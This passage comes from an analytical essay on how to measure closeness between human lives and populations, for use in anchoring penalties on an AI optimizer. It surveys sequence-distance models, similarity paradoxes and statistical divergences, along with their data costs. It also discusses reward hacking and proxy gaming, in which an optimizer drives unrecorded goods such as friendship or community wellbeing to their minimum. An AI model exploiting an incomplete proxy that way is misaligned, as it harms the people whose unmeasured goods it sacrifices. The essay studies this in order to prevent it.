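| LifeSentence | 0.627 | 8.10 | 5.21 |
| LSTM | 0.528 | 26.19 | 19.40 |
| GRU | 0.524 | 19.46 | 14.67 |
| XGBoost | 0.520 | 19.87 | 7.49 |

LifeSentence came first on every measure, and by a wide margin on edit distance. Its average of eight edits is still a lot, given that the complete lives in another of the study's tests contained about 17 events each. It is also hard to judge whether eight edits is close without knowing how many edits separate the lives of two randomly chosen Germans.

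Three reasonable measures of how lifelike the generated lives are each rank a different model second to LifeSentence. The LSTM is second by Jaccard overlap but has the worst Wasserstein distance of the six models that Liu and colleagues compared. Its overlap drops to 0.143 when repetitions count, so it was producing many of the right kinds of event in the wrong numbers. The worlds open to an AI under an anchoring penalty would likewise depend on which measure the designer had picked.

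For one man, born in 1940, LifeSentence reached an edit distance of 0. The model received his history up to age 25 and one later fact, a diagnosis at 66, and filled in the four decades between. It generated every type of event in the right order, with an average timing error of 1.71 years. The largest errors were in the start of his family. He had his first child at 34, and the model placed the birth at 30. Liu and colleagues present this case as an illustration. The result is far better than the average for the same task, about seven edits.

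They take the match as a sign of how well the model can reconstruct a life. It was possible because the man's recorded middle age followed what they call the "canonical male life-course arc": work, marriage, two children, a long stretch in the same occupation, and retirement. A model could get all of this right with no information about whether he liked his work or his wife, so anchoring a life to a sequence this easy to guess rules out very little.

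Most people's sequences are less standard than his. After eight events, 96% of the people in the data had a sequence that nobody else shared, and after ten events nearly everyone did. Two real people with the same long record, like Karin and Renate, would therefore be rare. That makes it less likely that ordinary lives will be confused with each other, but it offers less protection against an optimizer, which can arrange the events of a life to match a record. Unique records also don't have to describe very different lives. Twenty types of event allow 25.6 billion different sequences of eight, so people can have unique records that differ only in when they changed jobs.

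Another of the study's tests bears on whether a distance can protect something that it leaves out. Liu and colleagues removed one event from a person's record without marking the gap, and had the model identify what was missing. It named the right type 83% of the time overall, but the rate varied enormously:

| Missing event | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Start or end of service | 100% |
| End of a job | 99% |
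| End of education | 96% |
| Birth of a child | 74% |
| Divorce | 50% |
| Diagnosis | 27% |
| Widowhood | 25% |
| Starting to date | 17% |
| Becoming single | 15% |

Events that institutions organise are the easiest to recover, because someone who began military service must have finished it. Changes in relationships are mostly the hardest. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they inserted an event from a stranger's life and had the model identify it. The model was right 94% of the time overall, but it was least accurate on marriages and divorces, which are plausible at many points in many lives.

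If the rest of a record determines a missing event, holding the rest in place also holds that event in place, so the designer can leave it out of the distance. This works for the end of a job, but the rest of the record reveals very little about a change of partner, so a distance that omitted it would leave it almost free to vary. The figures exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because rare events are harder to guess than common ones even when they are equally connected to the rest of a life, and a better model might find traces that this one missed. But the figures cover only whether a relationship began or ended, and not the quality of a marriage that lasts, which produces no event.

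Events carry some information about how people feel. The model used only events, age and sex to reproduce the drop in life satisfaction and the sharper drop in health satisfaction that follow a diagnosis, though it overestimated the general level of both. So a world that kept everyone's events the same would probably keep some of the average pattern of satisfaction. But that average pattern doesn't capture the difference between Karin and Renate, because their events are identical.

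Liu and colleagues say that their 20 categories compress human experience, and they name moving house and involvement with the criminal justice system as major omissions. Both would be easy to add from government records, unlike friendship, which is also missing.

### Distances that a model learns

All of these measures use costs that someone had to choose. A designer could instead let a model learn what is close to what, and life2vec, the model trained on Danish registers, shows how that can work.

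Savcisens and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, it filled in hidden parts of people's records and judged whether events were in the right order. This gave each item in the records, such as a job title or a diagnosis, a position in a space of 280 dimensions. Items that play similar roles in people's records ended up near each other, without a sociologist having to decide how much swapping one for another should count. The model received the 100 income levels as arbitrary labels and arranged them in perfect order. It put travel agents beside travel consultants and the aviation industry. It also put heart implants beside heart failure, which the official classification lists in a different chapter.

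In the second stage, the model learned to predict an outcome, and to do so it compressed each person's whole sequence into one vector, a list of 280 numbers. One usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance between two vectors is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Once every person has a vector, a designer can compute the distance between any two lives without specifying any costs.

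But the vectors depend on which outcome the model is trained to predict. When Savcisens and colleagues trained the model to predict who would die within four years, it arranged people from low risk to high. The high-risk region contained mostly older people but also many younger ones, because the model predicted a similar outcome for them. They write that vectors for predicting a change of address or a choice of university "would be drastically different". Two people are close in this kind of space if their records support similar predictions about the chosen outcome.

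A designer who used the mortality vectors would thus hold in place people's predicted survival, along with whatever in the records helps to predict it. High income and a managerial job moved the model towards predicting survival, so the distance would respond to changes in those. Karin and Renate would be at the same point. A friendship would count only to the extent that losing it left a trace in the registers that helps to predict early death.

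This greatly extends the hand-built approach of treating states as similar when they lead to the same future. The distance now depends on the choice of training task, as it previously depended on the choice of costs. A designer could train on dozens of outcomes at once, so that people were close only if the model predicted similar outcomes for them in many areas of life. It would then be harder to find a bad world that matched the reference on every outcome. But the model would need recorded data for each one. The registers contained deaths, but only 9,794 people had complete answers to the personality questionnaire.

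### Why counting more features doesn't help

Every choice of features seems to favour something. A theorem by Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, shows that including all features and weighting them equally fails completely as a way around this.

Two recorded facts, whether a woman is employed and whether she is married, allow four kinds of women: employed and married, employed and single, jobless and married, and jobless and single. A feature is anything we can express with these two facts, such as "employed", "employed or single", or "employed if and only if married". Each of the four kinds either has a given feature or lacks it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 features, including the trivial ones that everybody or nobody has.

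Any two of the four kinds share exactly four of the 16 features. Four more belong only to the first, four only to the second, and four to neither. By this count, an employed wife is as similar to a jobless single woman, with whom she shares none of the original facts, as she is to a jobless wife, with whom she shares one. The result holds for any number of starting facts. The philosopher Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that Watanabe called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it would make a duckling and a swan as alike as two swans.

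If every changed world were equally far from the reference lives, an anchoring penalty would subtract the same amount from all of them, and no λ could steer the optimizer from an overrated world to a modest improvement. To be useful, a distance must treat some differences as bigger than others.

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion by counting the classes that things share. If the world contained three things, any two would share exactly two classes, the pair itself and the set of all three. Goodman also observed that judgments of similarity depend on which properties matter at the moment and how much, and that both can change quickly. A life insurer and a matchmaker would sort the same hundred people very differently without either being mistaken.

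Quine (1969) thought that counting only genuine properties, and throwing out the contrived ones, merely moved the difficulty, since we would then have to settle what counts as a property. Blumson reports that some writers have given up on overall similarity. Maclaurin and Sterelny, in a 2008 discussion of biodiversity, call the project of classifying organisms by overall similarity "hopeless".

### Miller's weather

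Watanabe's theorem needs a vast number of features, most of which nobody would use. The philosopher David Miller found a related problem that needs only three features. It comes from a debate about how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) surveys that debate.

Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted cold, rainy and windy weather. A second predicted cold, dry and still weather. The first made one mistake and the second made three, so the first seems to have been closer.

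Someone could then describe the same weather in different terms, calling a day "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, today is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The number of errors changes even though the forecasts are the same.

| | Today | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | yes | no | no |
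| Rainy | yes | yes | no |
| Windy | yes | yes | no |
| **Errors in these words** | | **1** | **3** |
| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Minnesotan | yes | no | yes |
| Arizonan | yes | no | yes |
| **Errors in these words** | | **3** | **1** |

The first forecaster is now wrong about everything and the second about only one thing. Both vocabularies can express the same information, because each can define the other's terms. Someone who grew up with "Minnesotan" could define a rainy day as one that is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan.

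The obvious objection is that nobody talks like this. "Minnesotan" resembles Goodman's invented word "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats grue and his own duckling as cases of a single phenomenon and proves a theorem meant to cover all such cases. If only such words caused the trouble, a designer could avoid them.

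But with lives, the same reversal can happen between two descriptions that a demographer might well use. Suppose someone in a reference life marries at 25 and has a first child at 30. In life A, the marriage comes at 30 and the child at 35. In life B, both come at 30. If we record the two ages and add up the differences, A is 5 + 5 = 10 years from the reference and B is 5 + 0 = 5, so B is closer. If we instead record the age at marriage and the gap between marriage and child, the reference is 25 and 5, A is 30 and 5, and B is 30 and 0. Now A is 5 years away and B is 10. The two descriptions contain the same information, but which life is closer depends on which one we use.

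Karin and Renate's case depends on facts that the code leaves out, so better records would help. They would not help here, because the code leaves out nothing and the answer still changes with the choice of features.

### Better and worse descriptions

Some descriptions can still be better than others. Blumson keeps the idea that similar things share properties, but weights each property by how natural or important it is. "Hot" and "rainy" then count for much more than "Minnesotan", and a swan is more like another swan than like a duckling. He argues that the main alternatives are worse. For example, some philosophers hold that only a few of our words correspond to real properties. Blumson thinks one well-known version of this view leaves each thing with at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other at all.

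Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, argues against Miller's standard that closeness to the truth should stay the same when translated into other concepts. If he is right, the two tables of errors don't contradict each other, since each is correct relative to its own concepts. This fits well with the practice of sequence analysis, where a researcher who wants to know whether late parenthood affects health has good reason to compare ages, and one who studies how couples settle into marriage has good reason to compare gaps.

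These replies are strong, and a designer doesn't need a measure that everyone would have to accept. But the replies are harder to apply to an anchoring penalty than to the weather. Heat and rain are natural properties in the sense that both physics and ordinary speech use them. No science picks out the natural properties of a life in the same way, so the designer would have to weight properties by importance. Deciding whether a divorce is a bigger change than a lost job, or whether freedom to leave a marriage counts for more than staying in one, requires a view about what makes lives go well. Anchoring was attractive because nobody could write that view down as an objective, but the designer now needs part of it to build the distance.

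The designer can have good reason to think that widowhood matters more than a change of job title without a complete theory of wellbeing, just as a doctor can tell a serious injury from a trivial one without a definition of health. Rough weights may be enough to keep the optimizer away from the strangest worlds, as long as it can't gain much by exploiting errors in them.

A cautious designer could also use several reasonable descriptions at once and base the penalty on the largest distance any of them gives. Lives A and B would then both be 10 years from the reference, and the optimizer couldn't make either look close by using the more favourable description. The list of descriptions would have to stay short, because admitting every possible one would make Watanabe's result apply again. Renate would still be at distance zero from Karin, since every description would draw on the same two identical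 records.

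## What closeness between whole populations guarantees

An AI that rearranges a society changes millions of lives at once, so the designer of an anchoring penalty also needs a measure of the distance between two populations. Statisticians have several, and a small distance guarantees more about the second population's wellbeing under some than under others. The stronger guarantees take far more records to check.

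A profile x is the complete list of one person's recorded features. P(x) is the share of reference lives with that profile, and Q(x) is the share of lives with it in the world the AI would bring about.

### The main measures

The simplest measure compares averages. If μᵢ is the average of feature i, such as weekly working hours or the share of people with a job, the distance is

‖μ(Q) − μ(P)‖ = √(Σ (μᵢ(Q) − μᵢ(P))²)

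It is zero whenever every feature has the same average in both populations.

Total variation compares the shares of whole profiles:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no profile in common. Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, interpret it in two ways. It is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event, so at a TV of 0.02, no group of profiles differs in its share of the population by more than two percentage points. It is also the smallest share of people whose profiles would have to change to turn one population into the other. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) adds that someone who sees one random profile and guesses which of the two populations it came from will be right at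 most ½(1 + TV) of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how much evidence a random person from the AI's world gives, on average, that they come from there and not from the reference:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q contains even one profile that P lacks. Cohen and colleagues show that two distributions can each have a tiny KL divergence to a third and still have an infinite one between them. So if the reference is a model fitted to real lives, the real lives and the AI's world can both be close to the model while the AI's world is infinitely far from the real lives.

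The chi-squared divergence divides each squared gap by the profile's share in the reference:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

A profile that was rare among the reference lives therefore incurs a very large penalty, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer this measure to KL. Two invented changes show the difference.

| Change | TV | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents rise from 50% to 59.9% | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
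| People in locked institutions rise from 0.1% to 10% | 0.099 | 0.37 | 9.8 |

Total variation is the same for both changes, but chi-squared is about 250 times as large for the second. The figures in the second row would be the same if the rare group were people who live past 100 in good health, so the optimizer's penalty doesn't depend on whether the rare outcome is good or bad.

None of these three measures takes account of how similar two profiles are, a fault that *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems* (2023) finds in total variation. If everyone in a town goes to bed at 22:05 instead of 22:00, total variation is 1, and it would also be 1 if they all went to bed at four in the morning. The Wasserstein distance repairs this by pairing people across the two populations as cheaply as possible, just as it paired ages across two lives:

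W(P, Q) = the smallest possible average of d(x, y) over all such pairings

Here d is a distance between two single lives, like the distances in the previous section. The Wasserstein distance for the town's two changes is five minutes and six hours, respectively. But it has every fault of d, so a population of Karins would be at distance zero from a population of Renates.

Most of these measures are cases of one general form. A test function f gives each profile a number, and the distance is the largest difference in average over a chosen set F of test functions:

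D(P, Q) = max over f in F of |average of f in Q − average of f in P|

If F consists of the weighted sums of features whose weights have a combined length of at most 1, this is the distance between averages. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) lists other cases. All functions with values between −1 and 1 give total variation (doubled, on the definition above), and all functions that never change faster than d give the Wasserstein distance. KL and chi-squared belong to another family, and *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) proves that total variation is the only distance in both families.

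If the true value of a life is one of the test functions in F, its average can't differ between the two populations by more than D, even if nobody knows which function it is. The choice of F therefore determines which theories of a good life the penalty protects.

### The guarantee from matching averages

The best-known guarantee of this kind comes from robotics. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a machine to learn tasks such as highway driving from demonstrations. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, a preference for the middle lane and other things, but can't say how much each counts. In a footnote, they remark that the true reward is perhaps the driver's "personal happiness", which nobody knows how to model.

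They assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1, that value is a weighted sum of the features, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Their version adds up features over time, with later moments counting for less, but the argument is the same for a population on a single date. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

V(Q) − V(P) = Σ wᵢ (μᵢ(Q) − μᵢ(P))

A sum of products is never larger than the product of the two lists' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the length of w is at most 1. Therefore

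|V(Q) − V(P)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(Q) − μ(P)‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the distance between the averages. If the share of people in work moves by three percentage points and the share in good health by four, ε is 0.05, and average value can't move by more than 0.05. The weights have dropped out. A designer who has no idea how much work matters compared with health can still promise this.

The bound limits improvement as well as harm. An AI that matches the averages exactly can't make any weighted sum of them better or worse.

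Now suppose that part of a life's value, u, depends on something that isn't among the features. The same steps give

|V(Q) − V(P)| ≤ ε + |average of u in Q − average of u in P|

Shrinking ε doesn't reduce the new term. Suppose half of a life's value comes from a secure income, which the records contain, and half from friendship, which they don't. If the AI's world leaves every income unchanged but reduces the share of people with friends from 80% to zero, ε is 0 and average value falls by 0.4.

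Abbeel and Ng allow for such a term and show that the machine will do worse than the demonstrator by at most a multiple of the largest size of u in any situation. This bound is reassuring only if unmeasured value is small everywhere, including in kinds of life that nobody has led. We may be unable to estimate its size even roughly from past data. For example, if nearly everyone in the reference has friends, friendship explains almost none of the differences in how well their lives go.

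### Two worlds with identical averages

A guarantee about weighted sums can fail even when the records contain every feature that matters. One example involves two worlds of 100 people, with records of who has a decent income and who has company.

| Profile | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Income and company | 50 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 50 |
| Company only | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

In both worlds, 50 people have an income and 50 have company, so the distance between the averages is zero. But no profile occurs in both worlds, so total variation is 1, its maximum, and KL and chi-squared are infinite. If d counts the features on which two people differ, the Wasserstein distance is 1, because every profile in A differs from every profile in B on exactly one feature.

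If value is a weighted sum, the two worlds are equally good, as guaranteed. If a life goes well only with both income and company, A has 50 good lives and B has none. If either one is enough to keep a person from despair, A has 50 people in despair and B has none. Under a penalty on averages, an optimizer could move everyone from one world to the other without being penalized, whichever view is right.

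Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, proves for computer-generated data that exact agreement on each feature separately does not constrain how the features are related. In the paper's example, two datasets have identical bell curves for each of two features, but the features rise together in one dataset and move in opposite directions in the other, so a regression gives slopes of opposite sign. Riasat also shows that the gap can grow without limit, though the paper acknowledges that this is partly due to the choice of units.

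Matching pairs of features as well would separate A from B, because the share of people with both income and company differs. It would also be manageable, since 33 features have only 528 pairs. But it can fail once health is added as a third feature. Suppose that in one world of 100 people, 25 have all three goods and 75 have exactly one, split evenly among the three. In another, 75 have exactly two, also split evenly, and 25 have none. The two worlds agree on every single feature and every pair, yet they share no profile. Researchers on synthetic data call the joint distribution of k features a k-way marginal (*Synthetic Tabular Data*, 2025), and the same construction extends to any k, so two worlds can match on every triple or larger group of k features and still differ once another feature is added.

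*A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data* (Dahal and Chattopadhyay, 2026) offers some evidence of how loosely real people's features are related. It introduces a score for invented survey respondents. For each answer, a model trained on real people estimates how likely that answer is, given the person's other answers, and divides this by the likelihood of the most likely answer. The score is the average of these ratios over all answers. Dahal and Chattopadhyay applied it to 34 waves of the General Social Survey, an American survey, covering 71,667 respondents and between 197 and 1,273 variables per wave.

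One set of invented respondents got each answer independently of the others, so a person's age had no bearing on whether they were widowed. These people still scored 94.5% of what real respondents did. The score probably stayed high because it averages over hundreds of questions, many with one dominant answer, so losing a few very important links barely changes it. This is more likely than what a defender of anchoring could conclude, that links between features matter little in practice. Dahal and Chattopadhyay themselves caution that equal scores don't establish equal distributions.

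A test on a health survey of older Americans is more worrying for anchoring. Synthetic people from one generator scored about 8% higher than real people, apparently because the generator favoured the most likely answer to each question. If an anchoring penalty used such a score, an AI could score better than real people do by making everyone more typical.

All these measures also treat a population as a collection of separate profiles. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes the resulting problem with synthetic emails, which can each look genuine even though the collection lacks the connections between messages found in a real archive. Populations of people have the same problem. Ninety-nine villagers who each have two close friends could form one ring that joins the whole village, or 33 closed groups of three. The profiles are identical in both cases, each listing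 two close friends, so every distance between them is zero. A designer could treat the whole village as the unit and record who knows whom, but there are far fewer villages than people to learn from.

### Closeness on the full description

Total variation on complete profiles gives a much stronger promise than matching averages does. For any function f that computes something from a profile,

TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

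where f(P) is the distribution of the results. This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because any event that we can state in terms of f is also an event about complete profiles, so the right-hand side has already taken its gap into account. KL and chi-squared obey the same rule. Closeness on the full description therefore implies closeness on every feature and every combination of features. The reverse fails, as worlds A and B show.

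If the description is full enough to determine the unmeasured term u, the average of u can differ between the two populations by at most TV × (largest u − smallest u), where TV is the total variation distance. Again, nobody has to specify what u is. But this limits only the average. In a population of eight billion, a total variation of 0.01 still allows an AI to do anything at all to 80 million people. A finite KL divergence at least excludes any profile that never occurs in the reference population.

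Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for chi-squared. It concerns the distribution of situations and actions that a system produces over time. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and r as the correlation between proxy and true reward there,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²))

With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a divergence of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.77. At a divergence of 9.8, the figure for the locked institutions, the formula guarantees only that any loss is at most about 0.41. Nobody needs to write down the true reward, but it must depend only on what the description contains. For example, the description must include friendship, but no one has to decide how much friendship counts.

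### The price in records

With only 33 yes-or-no features there are already 2³³ possible profiles, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance*, work out how many records are needed to estimate total variation, which is half the L₁ distance, when nothing is known about the distributions. With S possible profiles, simple counting needs many more than S records. The best method needs many more than S/ln S, which is about 376 million for 33 features. Estimating total variation to within 0.05 would take about 35 billion records, ignoring the constants in their formula. So "more profiles than people" is only a rough guide to when estimates become unreliable. These figures are also for the worst case, in which people are spread evenly over all profiles. Real lives are far more concentrated because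 some combinations of features, such as being five years old and widowed, almost never occur.

Even a government with everybody's records can't get a useful penalty by comparing the two actual populations, without estimation, if almost every profile is unique, as in the German panel. This year's population and next year's would have hardly a profile in common, so total variation would be close to 1 even if nothing important had changed. Every world would then get nearly the same penalty, as it would under Watanabe's equal weighting.

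Total variation is even harder to estimate for continuous features, such as exact income. It determines the lowest error rate with which anyone could tell two populations apart, a number between 0 and ½. Jiao and colleagues cite a classic result that, for any method of estimating this rate and any number of records, some pair of populations makes the estimate wrong by almost ¼ on average. Always answering ¼ without looking at the data would do about as well, since that answer is never off by more than ¼.

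KL instead has a ceiling on how much divergence anyone can certify from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) covers the case where someone knows one distribution completely but has only N samples from the other, much like a designer who can simulate the AI's world in full but has only records of the reference lives. Without further assumptions, no method can certify with high confidence that the divergence exceeds about ln N. With a record of everyone alive, that limit is about 23, so a world with a divergence of 30 might be impossible to tell apart from one with a divergence of 3,000. Closeness is no easier to certify, because the true divergence could be infinite if the AI's world contains one profile that doesn't occur in the sample.

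*Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that the typical error for the Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records and d here is the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many records, or about 8.6 billion times as many with 33 continuous features.

Estimating averages takes comparatively little data. The number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng need grows only slightly faster than the number of features. For a single snapshot of 33 features, with a permitted loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 47,000 people, fewer than the German panel contains. This is the best argument for the premise that workable distances rest on a few simple statistics.

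### Ways to avoid the price

Statisticians have known about these costs for decades and have found several ways to avoid them, mostly by assuming something about the data.

One assumption is that each feature depends directly on only a few others. A designer can then build the whole distribution from small tables, and *Fast Wasserstein rates for estimating probability distributions of probabilistic graphical models* (2025) shows that estimates improve much faster with more records when such a structure holds. However, the assumption can supply relationships that the data don't show, without readers noticing. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) discusses researchers who have savings and occupation in one dataset and occupation and race in another. These datasets don't determine how savings and race are related, so the researchers have to assume it, for instance by supposing that savings and race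 are unrelated within each occupation.

A designer who knew only the averages of worlds A and B, and assumed that income and company were unrelated, would put 25 people in each of the four profiles. The total variation from this reference is 0.5 to both A and B. If A were the real world, the penalty would treat B as an equally good match.

If a designer does have a fitted model, the distance is now much easier to calculate. Even when all features are independent, computing total variation exactly belongs to a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give an efficient approximation for mixtures, which describe a population as a number of types of life with independent features inside each type. The computation grows only moderately with the number of features and types, so a designer could compare two such models across all 8.6 billion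 profiles without listing them. The result is the distance between the models, which reflects the distance between the populations only as well as the models fit the people.

Another reply is that real data rarely fill all the dimensions available to them. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that the number of records needed to estimate the Wasserstein distance accurately depends on how many dimensions the data occupy. If human lives vary along only five, halving the error takes 32 times as many records. This reply is stronger than it may look because the scarce records are those of the reference lives, and an optimizer can't change how past lives were distributed. Assumptions about the AI's own world are much riskier, because the optimizer chooses that world.

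We can also use a weaker distance. The sliced Wasserstein distance blends all features into one number in many random ways, compares the populations on each blend, and averages the results. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies how this distance avoids the slowdown in high dimensions. The sliced distance still separates worlds A and B, because a blend such as income plus company gives 2 or 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B. It is about 0.37 between the two worlds, while the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 1. It is less sensitive, though, because a difference that shows up only when we consider thirty features together hardly changes any single blend.

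*Sparse Regularized Optimal Transport without Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves a similar result for a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance. Halving its error takes four times as many records, whatever the number of features. But *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* points out that, for a common kind of smoothing, a designer who wants the original distance must keep reducing the smoothing as records accumulate, and the number of records needed then grows with the number of features again.

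In practice, a designer would probably train a classifier to tell reference lives from the AI's. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in their simulators because they couldn't compute their divergence directly. A classifier can use every recorded feature and may detect links that nobody thought to list. If it succeeds, the populations differ, but if it fails, they may be close or the classifier may be too weak.

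The premise that workable distances rely on few features is therefore true only of distances that a designer estimates from records without further assumptions and expects to detect every possible difference. Sliced distances, fitted mixtures and classifiers can all use thousands of features, and they are workable by any ordinary standard. Each misses some differences, but a critic has to show that those differences matter.

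The data-processing inequality gives the critic a better argument. A record is computed from a life, so when lives are close, their records must be close too. But close records imply nothing about what the records omit, however much data we collect.

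## What an optimizer does to the features left out

The Danish registers don't record friendship. This omission does no harm as long as nobody uses the registers to decide what the world should be like. But an optimizer that ranks worlds by those records will tend to reduce friendship, or any other unrecorded feature, when doing so raises the score.

The simulated cars that blocked the on-ramps showed how a proxy that looks reliable can fail once it is optimised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends testing a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face, but cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse.

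Economists have studied a human version of this problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom with the basic result, from 1991, that agents shift their effort towards measurable tasks. This leaves them less time for unmeasured ones.

### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build this competition into a model of an AI system. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring an attribute that people care about, such as health or friendship. No attribute sᵢ can fall below its floor bᵢ. True utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. The designer can't write down U, so they give the AI a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes.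 The remaining attributes are "unmentioned".

Theorem 1 states that if the AI settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor.

To prove this, suppose the AI has settled on a state with the highest possible proxy value, but friendship, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. Lowering friendship by a small amount ε doesn't change the proxy, but it frees some resources. The AI can use them to raise income, which the proxy does include, by some small amount δ. This new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, so the old state can't have had the highest. The argument works however small δ is, so the AI would give up any amount of friendship for any gain in income.

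That need not be a disaster, since the unmentioned attributes might matter very little. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it is. Suppose that, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Then maximising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If the world doesn't have this property, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this doesn't happen. A typical reason for a world to have the property is diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it requires.

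Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Because of the squares, raising an attribute from 3 to 4 uses 7 of the 100, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure than wellbeing. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A proxy made of any other pair of attributes also leads to a loss in the end.

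An example with invented starting values shows why. Revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 6.4 each, for a total utility of 18.8. No attribute can fall below 0. Trading some diversity and wellbeing for revenue and engagement at first raises utility, which can reach its maximum of 20 with all four at 5. But the proxy is still rising at that point, so the system keeps trading until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and diversity and wellbeing are at 0, which leaves a total utility of 14.14.

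One reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, finds the theorems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) fairly simple once restated in prose, and thinks they depend heavily on the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute.

The proof assumes that reducing friendship always frees resources for something in the proxy, which is questionable for human lives. If people without friends fall ill, and the proxy includes health, then cutting friendship makes the proxy harder to raise, and the AI has a reason to leave friendship alone. It loses that reason once it finds a way to keep friendless people healthy that takes fewer resources than maintaining friendships, and a stronger optimizer is more likely to find one.

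### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

The harm disappears in the model if the AI can't affect the unmentioned attributes. The designer's proxy can then be the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in this proxy is an equal gain in utility.

This result is encouraging for anchoring, but it requires the penalty to hold in place exactly the attributes the score omits. The penalty can't do this if the designer builds both it and the score from the same records.

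Another NeurIPS reviewer notes that holding things fixed can be harmful. To keep a growing tree at a constant height, the AI has to keep cutting it. An AI that had to keep everyone's number of friends constant would have to stop lonely people from making friends.

The paper's other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the AI is wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. They then define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility of a little more of it, divided by the cost:

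sensitivityᵢ = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, small gains in the proxy also increase utility. In the recommender example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the starting values above, sensitivity is about 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and wellbeing, so the original proxy is a good one to start with. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and the designer should stop.

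Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed, the process leads to the best possible state.

But a designer who can rank attributes by sensitivity must already know how much each contributes to true utility. One reviewer remarks that the designer could then use true utility as the objective.

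### When the loss outweighs the gain

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks that compactness, the condition in Theorem 2, is the wrong one. He uses an example world in which only happiness x and beauty y matter. Value is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and a state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, and maximising it gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty.

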